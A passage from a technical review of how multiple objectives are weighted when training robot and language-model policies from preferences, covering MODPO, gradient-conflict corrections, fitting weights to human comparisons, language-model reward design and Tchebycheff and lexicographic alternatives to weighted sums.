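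In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) criticize MODPO for learning from one fixed combination of rewards. They also question whether users can express what they want as weights, since it is hard to say what 0.6 helpful and 0.4 safe means.

### The conflicting-gradient objection

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that when the gradients of two criteria point in partly opposite directions, an update along their weighted sum may improve one criterion and damage the other, even if a different update would improve both.

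For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient of the speed loss is (1, 0) while the gradient of the safety loss is (−0.6, 0.8). With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for safety, the weighted gradient is (0.68, 0.16). Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so a criterion improves if its own gradient has a positive dot product with the weighted gradient. The dot products are 0.68 for speed and −0.28 for safety, so speed improves and safety gets worse.

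RACO starts from the weighted gradient and adds a correction that favours the criterion doing worst. The correction is c times as long as the weighted gradient, where c is a constant. With c = 0.5, the direction in the example becomes (0.47, 0.44), and the dot products become 0.47 for speed and 0.07 for safety. Both criteria now improve, although speed improves more slowly than without the correction.

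The correction can go too far and favour a criterion that the user cares little about. RACO therefore caps each criterion's share of the correction at the user's weight. For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, a correction that would mix the two gradients in proportions of 0.3 and 0.7 uses 0.3 and 0.2 instead.

The researchers tested RACO on summaries that should be both good and short. In 60% of the 92,858 training examples, the better summary was the longer one. RACO gave the best trade-offs on both language models they trained. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved the quality of Llama 3.1's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise.

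The safety results were more mixed. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, a GPT-5.1 judge preferred RACO's answers to those of both competing methods on all four models, in 53% to 77% of comparisons. With equal weights, the range was 47% to 71%. The judge gave priority to harmlessness, so it didn't measure the trade-off the weights specified.

The experiments compared RACO with AMoPO, which adapts its weights during training, and with the weighted sum of DPO losses, which MODPO had already beaten in 2023, so they don't show whether RACO is better than MODPO's offset. MODPO has only one loss, in which the other criteria adjust the strength of each pair's gradient, so it has no separate gradients for RACO to correct.

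The theory also narrows the objection. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that RACO converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, which is also where ordinary training on that loss can settle. The correction changes the path training takes, which may lead a large network to a better solution, but it doesn't replace the weighted objective. The proof assumes that every step uses the full dataset, whereas the experiments used small batches.

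Some conflicts are also impossible to correct. If trajectory A is faster and B is safer, the speed loss raises the probability of A relative to B, and the safety loss lowers it. Their gradients on that pair point in opposite directions, so no update can reduce both losses on it. Any joint improvement must come from differences between pairs.

### Likelihoods for robot policies

Using MODPO on a robot requires the probability that the policy assigns to a recorded trajectory. VLAs that output actions as tokens provide this probability, although *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that token probabilities don't match physical errors. A token for a slightly different movement and a token for a very different one count as equally wrong.

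Flow-matching and diffusion policies, which both start from random noise, don't readily provide it. Liu (2026) explains in *CrossVLA* that computing it exactly for a flow policy takes too much computation to be practical, so researchers usually use the same squared-error substitute as *NORA-1.5*.

This substitute can work for ordinary DPO. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *DEFLECT* to train robots that keep moving while the policy computes the next actions. They treated actions generated from a later camera image as preferred over those from an outdated one. For one VLA on the LIBERO benchmark, average success rose from 74.2% to 85.8%. Liu reported a smaller gain on LIBERO, 1.15 points over the published results for the starting policy, but when Liu reran that policy, it averaged 98.0%, the same as after DPO.

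An offset requires more of the substitute, because it specifies how large the difference between two log-ratios should be. A squared error can't fall below zero, so if the reference policy's error on the preferred trajectory is 0.5 and β is 0.1, eliminating that error adds only 0.05 to βh. To reach a weighted margin of 1, training would also have to raise the error on the rejected trajectory by 9.5, which could make the robot's actions worse in general.

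*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in ordinary DPO for flow policies. The loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories, so training can make both less likely and produce actions unlike either. *FlowPRO* adds a penalty that grows as the implied score of either action moves away from zero. With a large offset, this penalty would work against the margin set by the weights.

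The squared error also differs from the log-likelihood bound by a factor that depends on the action and the noise, which Liu absorbs into β. A constant factor would change only the effective β and leave the exchange rates alone. Because this one varies, the same safety difference could shift the policy more for some movements than for others. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies with Density Transport* (2026) warns more generally that optimizing bounds on the log-likelihood gives biased gradients.

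A policy with usable probabilities would avoid these problems. *PrT-Flow* (2026) presents a flow policy that gives the probability of the final action directly. Flow-GRPO, which *JKO-GRPO* (2026) builds on, adds noise during generation so that each intermediate step has a known probability. These probabilities are for the steps, not the final action, so using them in MODPO would require a different derivation.

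### Calibrated scores and suitable pairs

The scores on the other criteria must also be on the right scale. In the robot example, a safety score twice as large as intended would change the offset from −2 to −4 and the starting gradient factor from 0.12 to 0.02. The scale of the speed score depends on the judge's consistency, while contact force is measured in newtons, so the two aren't automatically comparable. An engineer could fit the safety score to comparisons from the same judge, or adjust its scale on a test set. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses separate coefficients for the policy's log-ratios and the margin's strength, which would allow this adjustment without changing β.

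The constant Z cancels only if both trajectories start from the same state. Wu and colleagues show how to collect such pairs on a real robot. When the robot makes a mistake, an operator moves it back to an earlier state, restores the scene and demonstrates the correct action. On four two-armed tasks, including inserting a USB plug, their method had the highest success rate of the five compared. The correction gives only one overall label, so a MODPO version would still need a judgment on a single criterion and scores for the others.

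### The closest robot studies

No published robot study appears to use MODPO's offset, so the evidence for it comes from language models. The robotics methods described in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) use other techniques, such as human corrections. *NeurRAFT* (2026) trains a motion planner for robot arms with DPO, but ranks planned paths only by clearance from obstacles.

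Research on self-driving cars comes somewhat closer. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) builds pairs that differ on one criterion, such as time to collision, while the others stay about the same. M_rest is close to zero for these pairs, so the MODPO offset would be almost zero too. Its planner scored about 0.2 points higher on a combined driving measure than one trained on ordinary pairs.

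*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up weighted logarithms of the scores instead of the scores themselves. The logarithm of a score near zero is a large negative number, so good progress can't make up for a likely collision. The preference loss treats a trajectory as desirable if its total is above −0.6 and undesirable if it is below −1.0. The loss has no offset for the size of the margin.

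## How the weights are chosen

Every method so far needs someone to supply the weights. Chen and colleagues, for instance, set the three weights in *MAPL* by hand. An engineer can instead fit the weights to people's choices between trajectories or use a language model to propose them.

### Tuning by hand

To tune the weights by hand, an engineer picks initial values, trains a policy, watches the robot, and then repeatedly adjusts whichever weights seem to be at fault and retrains. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers behind eight self-driving papers described their reward design process. All eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners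 they surveyed had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The loop requires many training runs because each new setting needs a new policy. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the trade-off, so n criteria have n − 1 ratios to set. With three criteria and five candidate values for each ratio, a full search covers 25 settings, or 125 training runs if each setting is run with five random seeds. The expert quadruped reward has ten terms, so the same search would cover almost two million settings. Engineers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so they rely on intuition.

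Checking weights against recorded attempts is much cheaper than retraining. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The practitioners tried to match an expert's choices in 15 pairs of video clips. After every change, they saw the return of each clip under the new weights, without any training. Six of them also saw a summary score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

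(pairs ranked as the expert did − pairs ranked the other way) / number of pairs

so agreeing on 13 of 15 pairs gives 0.73. The researchers then trained policies with everyone's final weights. The lander touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the other group. The groups were tiny, with six and five people. Both could see the returns from which the coefficient is computed, so the benefit came from having a running total. Tuning was still laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

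Weights tuned in this way may suit only one training setup. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent should avoid hunger as much of the time as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07. One reward function led to a score of 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another. An engineer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to tune the weights again, and a comparison of two algorithms is unfair if the reward was tuned for only one of them.

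The researchers also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning as they designed rewards for this grid. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final reward functions encoded the task correctly, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. Most participants judged how good each situation was in isolation and didn't consider how rewards add up over time. One gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

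These failures suggest testing weights in situations that the engineer didn't use for tuning. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for finding such situations. In one, a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which had looked easy. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a hand-written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations. Their robot infers which other objectives fit that evidence and acts cautiously in new situations where those objectives conflict.

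### Fitting weights to comparisons

Someone who can't say how many seconds a hard contact is worth can often still pick the better of two attempts. Let d_i be the preferred attempt's score on criterion i minus the rejected attempt's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a whole set of answers is

likelihood(w) = product over pairs of σ( w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n )

The fitted weights are the ones that maximize this product. The formulas for the criteria stay fixed, so the only parameters to fit are the n weights, far fewer than a reward model has. The negative log-likelihood is also convex in the weights, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a poor local minimum.

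Suppose a person compares pairs of attempts at placing the cup on the shelf. In every pair, one attempt is faster and the other has fewer hard contacts.

| Pair | Time saved by the faster attempt | Extra hard contacts in the faster attempt | Choice | Implied value of one contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 1 | Gentler | More than 4 s |
| 2 | 8 s | 1 | Faster | Less than 8 s |
| 3 | 12 s | 2 | Gentler | More than 6 s |

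After three answers, the exchange rate must be between 6 and 8 seconds per contact. If the two weights sum to one, the weight on contacts is between 0.86 and 0.89.

These limits are strict only if the person never makes a mistake. The logistic model allows for mistakes, which makes the limits gradual. With the weight on time set to 1, an exchange rate of 7 gives these three answers a joint probability of 61%. A rate of 9 gives 27%, so it remains plausible, while a rate of 3 gives 0.07%.

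The answers determine the exchange rate but not the overall size of the weights, because of the link between weights and noise described in *The Missing Coefficients*. If the person picks the gentler attempt 73% of the time in pair 1, a margin of 1 with a noise level of 1 fits this result as well as a margin of 10 with a noise level of 10. Repeating the question doesn't help distinguish the two. Researchers therefore fix either the noise or the size of the weights by convention.

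Fixing both the sum of the weights and the noise level is a mistake, because it limits how strong a preference the model can represent. If both are 1, the margin in favour of the gentler attempt in pair 1 is w_contact − 4 w_time, which is at most 1, so the model can't predict the gentler choice with a probability above 73%. For someone who makes that choice 95% of the time, the best fit to this pair would give time no weight, even if the person does care about time. An engineer who wants weights that sum to one should fit the noise level along with them.

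Careless answers can also distort the fit. When a label contradicts a large margin, the logistic loss grows roughly in proportion to that margin, so one wrong click on an obvious pair can outweigh several correct answers. Muslimani and colleagues propose a loss with a ceiling:

loss = 1 − tanh( α × margin in favour of the preferred attempt )

No pair can contribute more than 2, and α controls how quickly the loss levels off. Reward models trained with this loss did at least as well as those trained with the logistic loss on three simulated control tasks. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they produced more distinct driving styles.

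No loss function can recover a criterion that is missing from the list. If the person dislikes loud motors and nobody measures noise, the fit will attribute those choices to time and contacts. The weighted sum may also have the wrong form, for example if a second contact is much worse than the first. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, which can fit such a preference but does not give a single exchange rate that an engineer can read and question.

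Sometimes the person can't choose between two attempts. Researchers commonly discard these pairs, as Drago and colleagues point out, but they can still help locate the exchange rate. If the person finds the attempts equally good, the exchange rate must be close to the one at which that pair ties. If the person thinks the attempts can't be compared, there may be no single exchange rate to find.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

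The three pairs in the table are unusually informative. If the first two answers put the exchange rate between 4 and 8 seconds, asking about a pair that ties at 20 seconds would be a waste because the answer is predictable. Active querying avoids such questions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia, 2017) introduced it for learning robot reward weights.

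Their robot keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer:

new p(w) ∝ old p(w) × σ( w_1 d_1 + … + w_n d_n )

It then looks for a pair where either answer would rule out much of the remaining distribution. In the cup example, the answer for a pair that ties at 6 seconds would cut the interval in half.

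An unpredictable answer isn't always informative, however. If two attempts are almost identical, the person will guess, and the answer reveals nothing about the weights. A better measure is the information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

For two nearly identical attempts, both terms are high and the difference is close to zero. This is also why pair 3 is a better question than a choice between saving 6 seconds and avoiding one contact. The options in each question tie at the same exchange rate, but the margin in pair 3 is twice as large. If the person's true rate is 7 seconds and the weight on time is 1, they choose the gentler attempt 88% of the time in pair 3, compared with 73% in the smaller choice. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) develops this user-friendly query selection.

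Searching for the best pair after every answer makes the person wait. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* selects several pairs at once instead. One of its methods uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ from one another, so the questions in a batch don't all test the same thing.

### Fitted weights for criteria written by a language model

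Fitting weights still requires a formula for each criterion. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, a two-page student abstract, Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026) have a language model write these formulas as code. They first train a policy with equal weights. They then fit the weights to human comparisons, requiring the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, and update the policy without retraining it from scratch. The fitting and the update can be repeated as preferences change.

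The policy update combines two directions:

g = ∇J − λ × (direction along the Pareto front)

Here ∇J is the gradient of the ordinary policy loss under the new weights, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Continuous Pareto exploration, an existing method, estimates the direction along the front. The idea is that the old policy already makes a good trade-off, so training should move it to a different trade-off without passing through policies that are worse on everything.

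A policy exactly on the front can't improve on one criterion without doing worse on another, so the method can at best avoid unnecessary losses. Liu, Kong and Zhang describe the direction along the front as a safe path that avoids losses on any criterion, which can't be true for such a policy.

They tested it with five random seeds on each of four simulated manipulation tasks, two from the Meta-World benchmark (unlocking a door and opening a window) and two from ManiSkill2 (opening a cabinet door and picking up household objects). They compared it with an expert-designed reward, a reward written by a language model, and Self-Alignment. Self-Alignment, introduced in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), corrects a reward's parameters when the reward ranks attempts differently from the language model.

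On the Meta-World tasks, the new method closely matched the expert reward and learned faster than the reward written by a language model. On ManiSkill2, it trained more steadily than Self-Alignment and beat the expert reward at opening the cabinet door. The abstract claims better performance than expert rewards on most tasks, but near-ties on two of the four tasks don't support "most".

The experiments measure only the success rate, so they don't show whether the fitted weights captured what people wanted. A robot could open every door and still be rougher than people would like. The experiments also don't test fitted weights with ordinary training, so the contribution of the Pareto term is unknown. The two pages don't include the number of comparisons, who made them or the final weights, and the experimental settings are in an online appendix.

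### Language models that propose the weights

A language model can also choose the weights. The best-known early system that does this is Eureka (2024). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares several such systems, describes how it works. A language model takes the task description and the simulator's code and writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. The language model is then given a record of how each term of that reward changed during training, and revises the reward. This automates the engineer's loop but still needs a training run for every candidate, so a search with eight candidates in each of five rounds, as in the paper's benchmark, trains 40 policies.

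Most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly change the coefficients. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this is why extra rounds bring diminishing returns. On most tasks, the rewards didn't become more similar to the benchmarks' own rewards over five rounds, even though the policies improved. Good performance on a task is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the weights a designer would have chosen.

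Some successors let the language model write the reward terms but set the numerical parameters another way. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the weights and uses it to choose which weights to try next. R* has a language model write programs that compare trajectory segments, then fits the reward's parameters to the resulting preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, so no human has to compare the segments.

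*MLREF*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), combines a language model's judgment with evidence from training, because weights from the language model alone were inconsistent between rounds. Each reward term gets one score from the language model for its relevance and another for how closely its value followed task performance during training. The term's weight is a weighted combination of the two scores, each smoothed over rounds. On 17 simulated tasks, *MLREF* outperformed the strongest earlier methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation.

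The correlation score has two weaknesses as a guide to preferences. It doesn't depend on the size of a term, so two terms can get the same score even if one varies a hundred times as much as the other and dominates the total. It is also higher for terms that rise with task performance. A penalty for rough contact could get a low score just because the robot touches more objects as it learns the task, even though that is when the penalty matters.

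A narrower approach is to let a language model change the weights but not the criteria. In *SUN*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent write a program that defines each stage of a manipulation task. A controller tests the program in simulation, and the agent can't change the definitions after they pass. It can then adjust the relative weights inside each stage's progress score:

progress = 1 − (w_1 c_1 + … + w_n c_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

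where c_i is the cost for one requirement, such as the distance to a handle. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps their overall size from affecting the score. If the success rate falls too far below its previous peak, training stops and the agent tries new weights. It can also change how far the policy may depart from a starting policy that imitates successful demonstrations.

Across nine simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 12.9% for Eureka, which used 3.9 times as much computing time. Most of this difference can't come from the weights, because reinforcement learning with the same kind of stage reward but without the imitated starting policy failed on every task. The Eureka runs show that a search can fit its training conditions too closely. On a task of pushing an emergency stop button, Eureka's success rate fell from a best of 60.5% during training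 to 25.9% in the final evaluation.

All these searches depend on the measure they use to pick a winner. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy for scratching a person's arm did well on the task reward but poorly on the separate *Assistax* reward for human preferences. At one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Judging from video doesn't reliably solve this, because force is hard to see. The correlation between people's ratings of task completion and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World but only 0.36 on *Assistax*. A search for good weights therefore has to measure every criterion that matters, including those that don't affect success.

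### Combining a measurement with a human score

Some qualities are easy to measure and others need a human eye. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds for a robot arm that peels apples and potatoes. An expert labels the thickness of the peel in short segments, and fixed tables convert the labels to scores between 0 and 1. The expert also rates each whole stroke from 0 to 9 for qualities such as continuity and smoothness, and another table converts this rating to the same range. The reward for each step is

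r = α × thickness score + (1 − α) × overall score

with α = 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. If the thickness score is below 0.1, the reward is the thickness score alone.

The value of α determines how much thickness counts relative to overall quality. On apples, a given change in the thickness score counts 5.7 times as much as the same change in the overall score, and on potatoes three times as much. The researchers give thickness more weight on apples because apple skin is thinner. An apple segment of ideal thickness in a mediocre stroke with an overall score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.925. A segment that is too thick, with a thickness score of 0.3, earns 0.405 in an otherwise perfect stroke. If the knife cuts far too deep, the thickness score is 0 and the threshold removes the credit for overall quality, which would otherwise be 0.15.

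A reward model learns to predict these values. The robot then learns small corrections to its original policy by imitating recorded actions, and actions with higher rewards have more influence. The researchers tested each version five times on each food and counted an overall rating above 3 as a success.

| Reward used for finetuning | Apple success | Apple rating | Potato success | Potato rating |
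|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness and overall quality | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Overall quality only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| No finetuning | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |

Training on overall quality alone lowered the overall rating, probably because every step of a stroke gets the same overall score, which doesn't distinguish the good parts from the bad. The thickness labels supply that detail, so a measured criterion can help training even when the goal is a better human rating.

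With five attempts per version, many of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also compares using both scores with using only one, so it doesn't show whether 0.85 is a better weight than 0.5. Lin and colleagues set the weights and tables separately for each food, so a new food would need new weights and tables.

### Whose preferences the weights express

One expert provided all the labels in the peeling study. In the Lunar Lander study, practitioners tried to match the choices of an expert who was one of the researchers. Weights from such studies reflect one person's trade-offs, and a second person might have chosen differently. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters mostly agreed on whether a robot had completed its task (correlation 0.83) but agreed less on whether it had moved naturally (0.54).

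Pooling answers from people who disagree can hide the disagreement. Suppose one person would accept a hard contact to save 2 seconds, while another would accept it only to save 20. If both answer the same questions, they choose differently on every pair in which the rougher run saves between 2 and 20 seconds per extra hard contact. The logistic model fits these even splits with margins close to zero, just as it would if one person were unsure. The fitted exchange rate falls between theirs, so the robot is too slow for one person and too rough for the other. If one of them answers more questions, the rate moves towards that person's preference.

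Some methods give more influence to more reliable judges. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) models raters as differing in competence. Weighting judges by reliability makes sense when the question has a correct answer, such as which of two attempts was smoother. It is less suitable for setting exchange rates between objectives, because a person who values time more than gentleness isn't making a mistake.

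Even one person's answers may be misleading. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, warns that the coefficient is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. For example, someone watching a video of a robot washing a patient may prefer the quicker attempt because they can't see how hard the robot is pressing on the patient's skin.

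When the criteria have fixed formulas, an engineer can fit separate weights for each person, since a few well-chosen questions may be enough. This keeps people's disagreements visible, but someone still has to decide whose weights to use when the robot affects several people at once, such as a patient who wants gentle handling and a carer who needs the task done quickly.

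## How fixed weights shape the learned behaviour

Fixed weights apply to every attempt, including kinds the engineer didn't consider when choosing them. In the cup example, with weights of 1 for time and 6 for hard contacts, one contact counts as much as six seconds. A robot that saves 13 seconds by knocking the shelf twice therefore comes out one point ahead, and so does a robot that saves 61 seconds with ten knocks. Raising the contact weight increases the penalty for each knock, but a large enough time saving still outweighs it. *GRAPE*'s efficiency variant made a similar trade on the physical robot, taking fewer steps but colliding more often.

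A fixed contact weight can stop the robot from trading contacts for speed only if the time it can save is limited. If every attempt takes between 10 and 60 seconds and each second counts for one point, speed can contribute at most 50 points to a margin, so a contact weight above 50 makes one extra contact worse than any delay. But weights that heavy can stop the robot from doing the task at all.

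### When standing still is the best policy

A robot can avoid all collisions by never moving. Suppose a success earns 10 points, each hard contact subtracts w_contact points, and time is not penalised. The table compares the average return of three invented policies at three contact weights.

| Policy | Success rate | Hard contacts per attempt | w_contact = 0.2 | w_contact = 2 | w_contact = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
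| Stands still | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beginner | 5% | 2 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −39.5 |
| Skilled | 90% | 0.5 | +8.9 | +8.0 | −1.0 |

At a weight of 20, standing still has a higher return than even the skilled policy, so a perfect learning algorithm would produce a robot that does nothing. The problem is harder to diagnose at a weight of 2, because the skilled policy is clearly the best of the three. But the robot starts as a beginner, and any movement a beginner makes lowers its return. Training may teach it to stop moving, after which it collects no data on how to succeed. A time penalty lowers the return for standing still, but it lowers the beginner's return by nearly as much, because a beginner usually runs out of time too.

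Positive terms can also keep a robot in place. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot earned a reward for lining up with its target. During training it often rotated on the spot until time ran out, because it could collect this reward without leaving its position. The reward function also included a movement term, which helped by discouraging the robot from staying in one place.

### What happens when one weight changes

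Hao's simulated arm, which reaches past two pillars it can't sense, shows how a heavier weight changes trained policies. The avoidance term, which has a default weight of 1.5, penalizes the arm for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. It competes with a penalty of 0.05 for every step.

With the avoidance term, the average path was 0.57 to 0.59 metres long, depending on whether the reward also included a bonus for progress. Without the avoidance term, it was 0.48 metres. The arm trained on the full reward reached its goal without a collision in 94.3% of attempts. In the other 5.7% it ran out of time without touching a pillar, mostly when the goal was at the far edge of the workspace. The arm trained without the avoidance term succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, which isn't a significant difference, so the longer path brought little benefit with the pillars used in training. But when Hao widened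 the pillars from a radius of 3 centimetres to 5.5, collision-free success was 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

Hao also trained the arm with half and twice the default weight, using ten random seeds for each setting:

| Weight on avoidance | Smallest clearance | Path length | Collision-free success | Same, with the widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 0.515 m | 91.0% | 51.8% |
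| 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 0.581 m | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 0.764 m | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Clearance and path length both increase with the weight, as the exchange rate predicts. At a weight of 3.0 the arm almost never collides, but in three of the ten runs it never learned to reach the goal. This looks like the beginner's problem in the previous table, although the figures don't show whether the arm stood still or wandered in those runs. The best weight is in the middle of the range, but an engineer could not have worked out its value from the reward formula.

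Raising the collision penalty didn't produce as much caution as the avoidance term. Without that term, Hao raised the penalty from 0.2, where the average clearance was 9.6 millimetres, to 5 and then to 10. At 5, the clearance was 9.9 millimetres and only one run out of ten still succeeded at least half the time with the widest pillars. At 10, the clearance was 17.3 millimetres and only two runs did. The penalty had little effect because two trajectories that both miss the pillar tie on the collision term, so the margin favours the shorter one, however close it passes. The small gain at a penalty of 10 may come from the pillars' random drift of up to 15 millimetres, which makes a close pass risky.

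A heavier weight can't replace a better score. A lightly weighted criterion can still be necessary, since *MAPL* failed to train without smoothness, which had the lowest weight.

### Trade-offs that no weights can select

Some reasonable policies never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the three available policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on speed and gentleness. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the weight on speed is w and the weight on gentleness is 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of the first two is always at least 0.5, so it always exceeds the third policy's 0.4.

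*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, explains the geometry. If each policy is a point on a graph, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum moves the line outward until it reaches the last available point. The third policy lies behind the line joining the other two, so the moving line always reaches one of those two last. A policy scoring (0.6, 0.6) would lie beyond the line joining them, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

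Weights also give poor control when part of the Pareto front curves inward. The best policy is the fast, rough one at w = 0.51 and the slow, gentle one at w = 0.49. An engineer who gradually adjusts the weight to get moderate behaviour will see no change at first, then a sudden switch.

Weighted sums are still adequate if the robot can choose between policies at random and only average scores matter. The robot could flip a coin before each attempt and follow the fast policy on heads and the gentle one on tails. Its average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both criteria. In general, any policy that no choice of weights would select is matched or beaten by a mixture of policies that some choice of weights would select.

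Whether only averages matter depends on the job. The owner of a robot that sorts thousands of parcels may care only about total throughput and breakages, in which case the coin flip is fine. But a patient washed every morning by a robot using the coin flip would get a rough wash half the time. If each policy's scores are the same on every attempt and the patient needs at least 0.3 on both criteria each time, only the moderate policy ever meets that requirement.

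### Scoring by the worst criterion

Tchebycheff scalarization, an older technique from multi-objective optimization, can select the moderate policy. The engineer picks an ideal score z_i for each criterion, at or slightly beyond the best achievable value. Training then minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

T = max over i of w_i (z_i − r_i)

With ideals of 1 and equal weights of 0.5, the shortfalls in the example are:

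| Policy | Weighted shortfall in speed | Weighted shortfall in gentleness | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The moderate policy wins here, as it does for any weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625. Extra speed can't make up for poor gentleness, because only the larger shortfall counts.

That property also makes training harder. At any moment only the worst criterion provides a gradient, and when a different criterion becomes the worst, the gradient changes abruptly. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use a smoothed version for robots and maximize

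S = −μ log [ exp(w_1 (z_1 − r_1)/μ) + … + exp(w_n (z_n − r_n)/μ) ]

The formula behaves like the Tchebycheff score when μ is small, because the largest shortfall dominates the sum, and like a weighted sum when μ is large. The PASTA method starts with a large μ and lowers it during training, but raises it again whenever too many pairs of criteria have conflicting gradients. It also removes the conflicting part of each gradient before updating the policy.

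In the main test, a ground robot had to find scattered objects, explore its surroundings and limit its exposure, as it might when monitoring a fragile habitat. The researchers trained it in simulation with eight weight settings and five seeds, and also ran it outdoors. They measured hypervolume, the volume of score space that the resulting policies dominate. PASTA reached 0.291, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.122 for the plain Tchebycheff score. Versions with a fixed μ ranged from 0.125 to 0.200. PASTA also had a higher hypervolume overall than the other methods on two tasks with small quadrotors, one of which involved weaving between other drones.

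These results are weaker evidence for the Tchebycheff formula than the headline suggests, because most of the gain seems to come from removing conflicts between gradients, a step that the weighted-sum baseline lacked. Without that step, PASTA scored 0.187, slightly below the weighted sum. With it and a fixed μ, PASTA scored between 0.262 and 0.290 at every value of μ tested. The published policy update weights the adjusted gradients equally, and the Tchebycheff weights enter only through the critic's loss.

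Hypervolume also favours moderate policies. Measured from (0, 0), a policy scoring (1, 0) has a hypervolume of zero and one scoring (0.4, 0.4) has 0.16, although a user who cares only about speed would prefer the first. A higher hypervolume doesn't show that a policy lies in a dent in the Pareto front, because the weighted-sum policies may have trained badly. The clearest finding is that the plain Tchebycheff score did worst in practice, although it can select any trade-off in theory.

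### Strict priorities

For some pairs of criteria, no exchange rate is acceptable. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, give the example of a delivery robot that should keep off lawns unless the only other route crosses a kerb it can't climb. Avoiding more lawn can't make up for an impassable kerb. They want a lexicographic order, in which the less important criterion is used only to choose between options that are equally good on the more important one.

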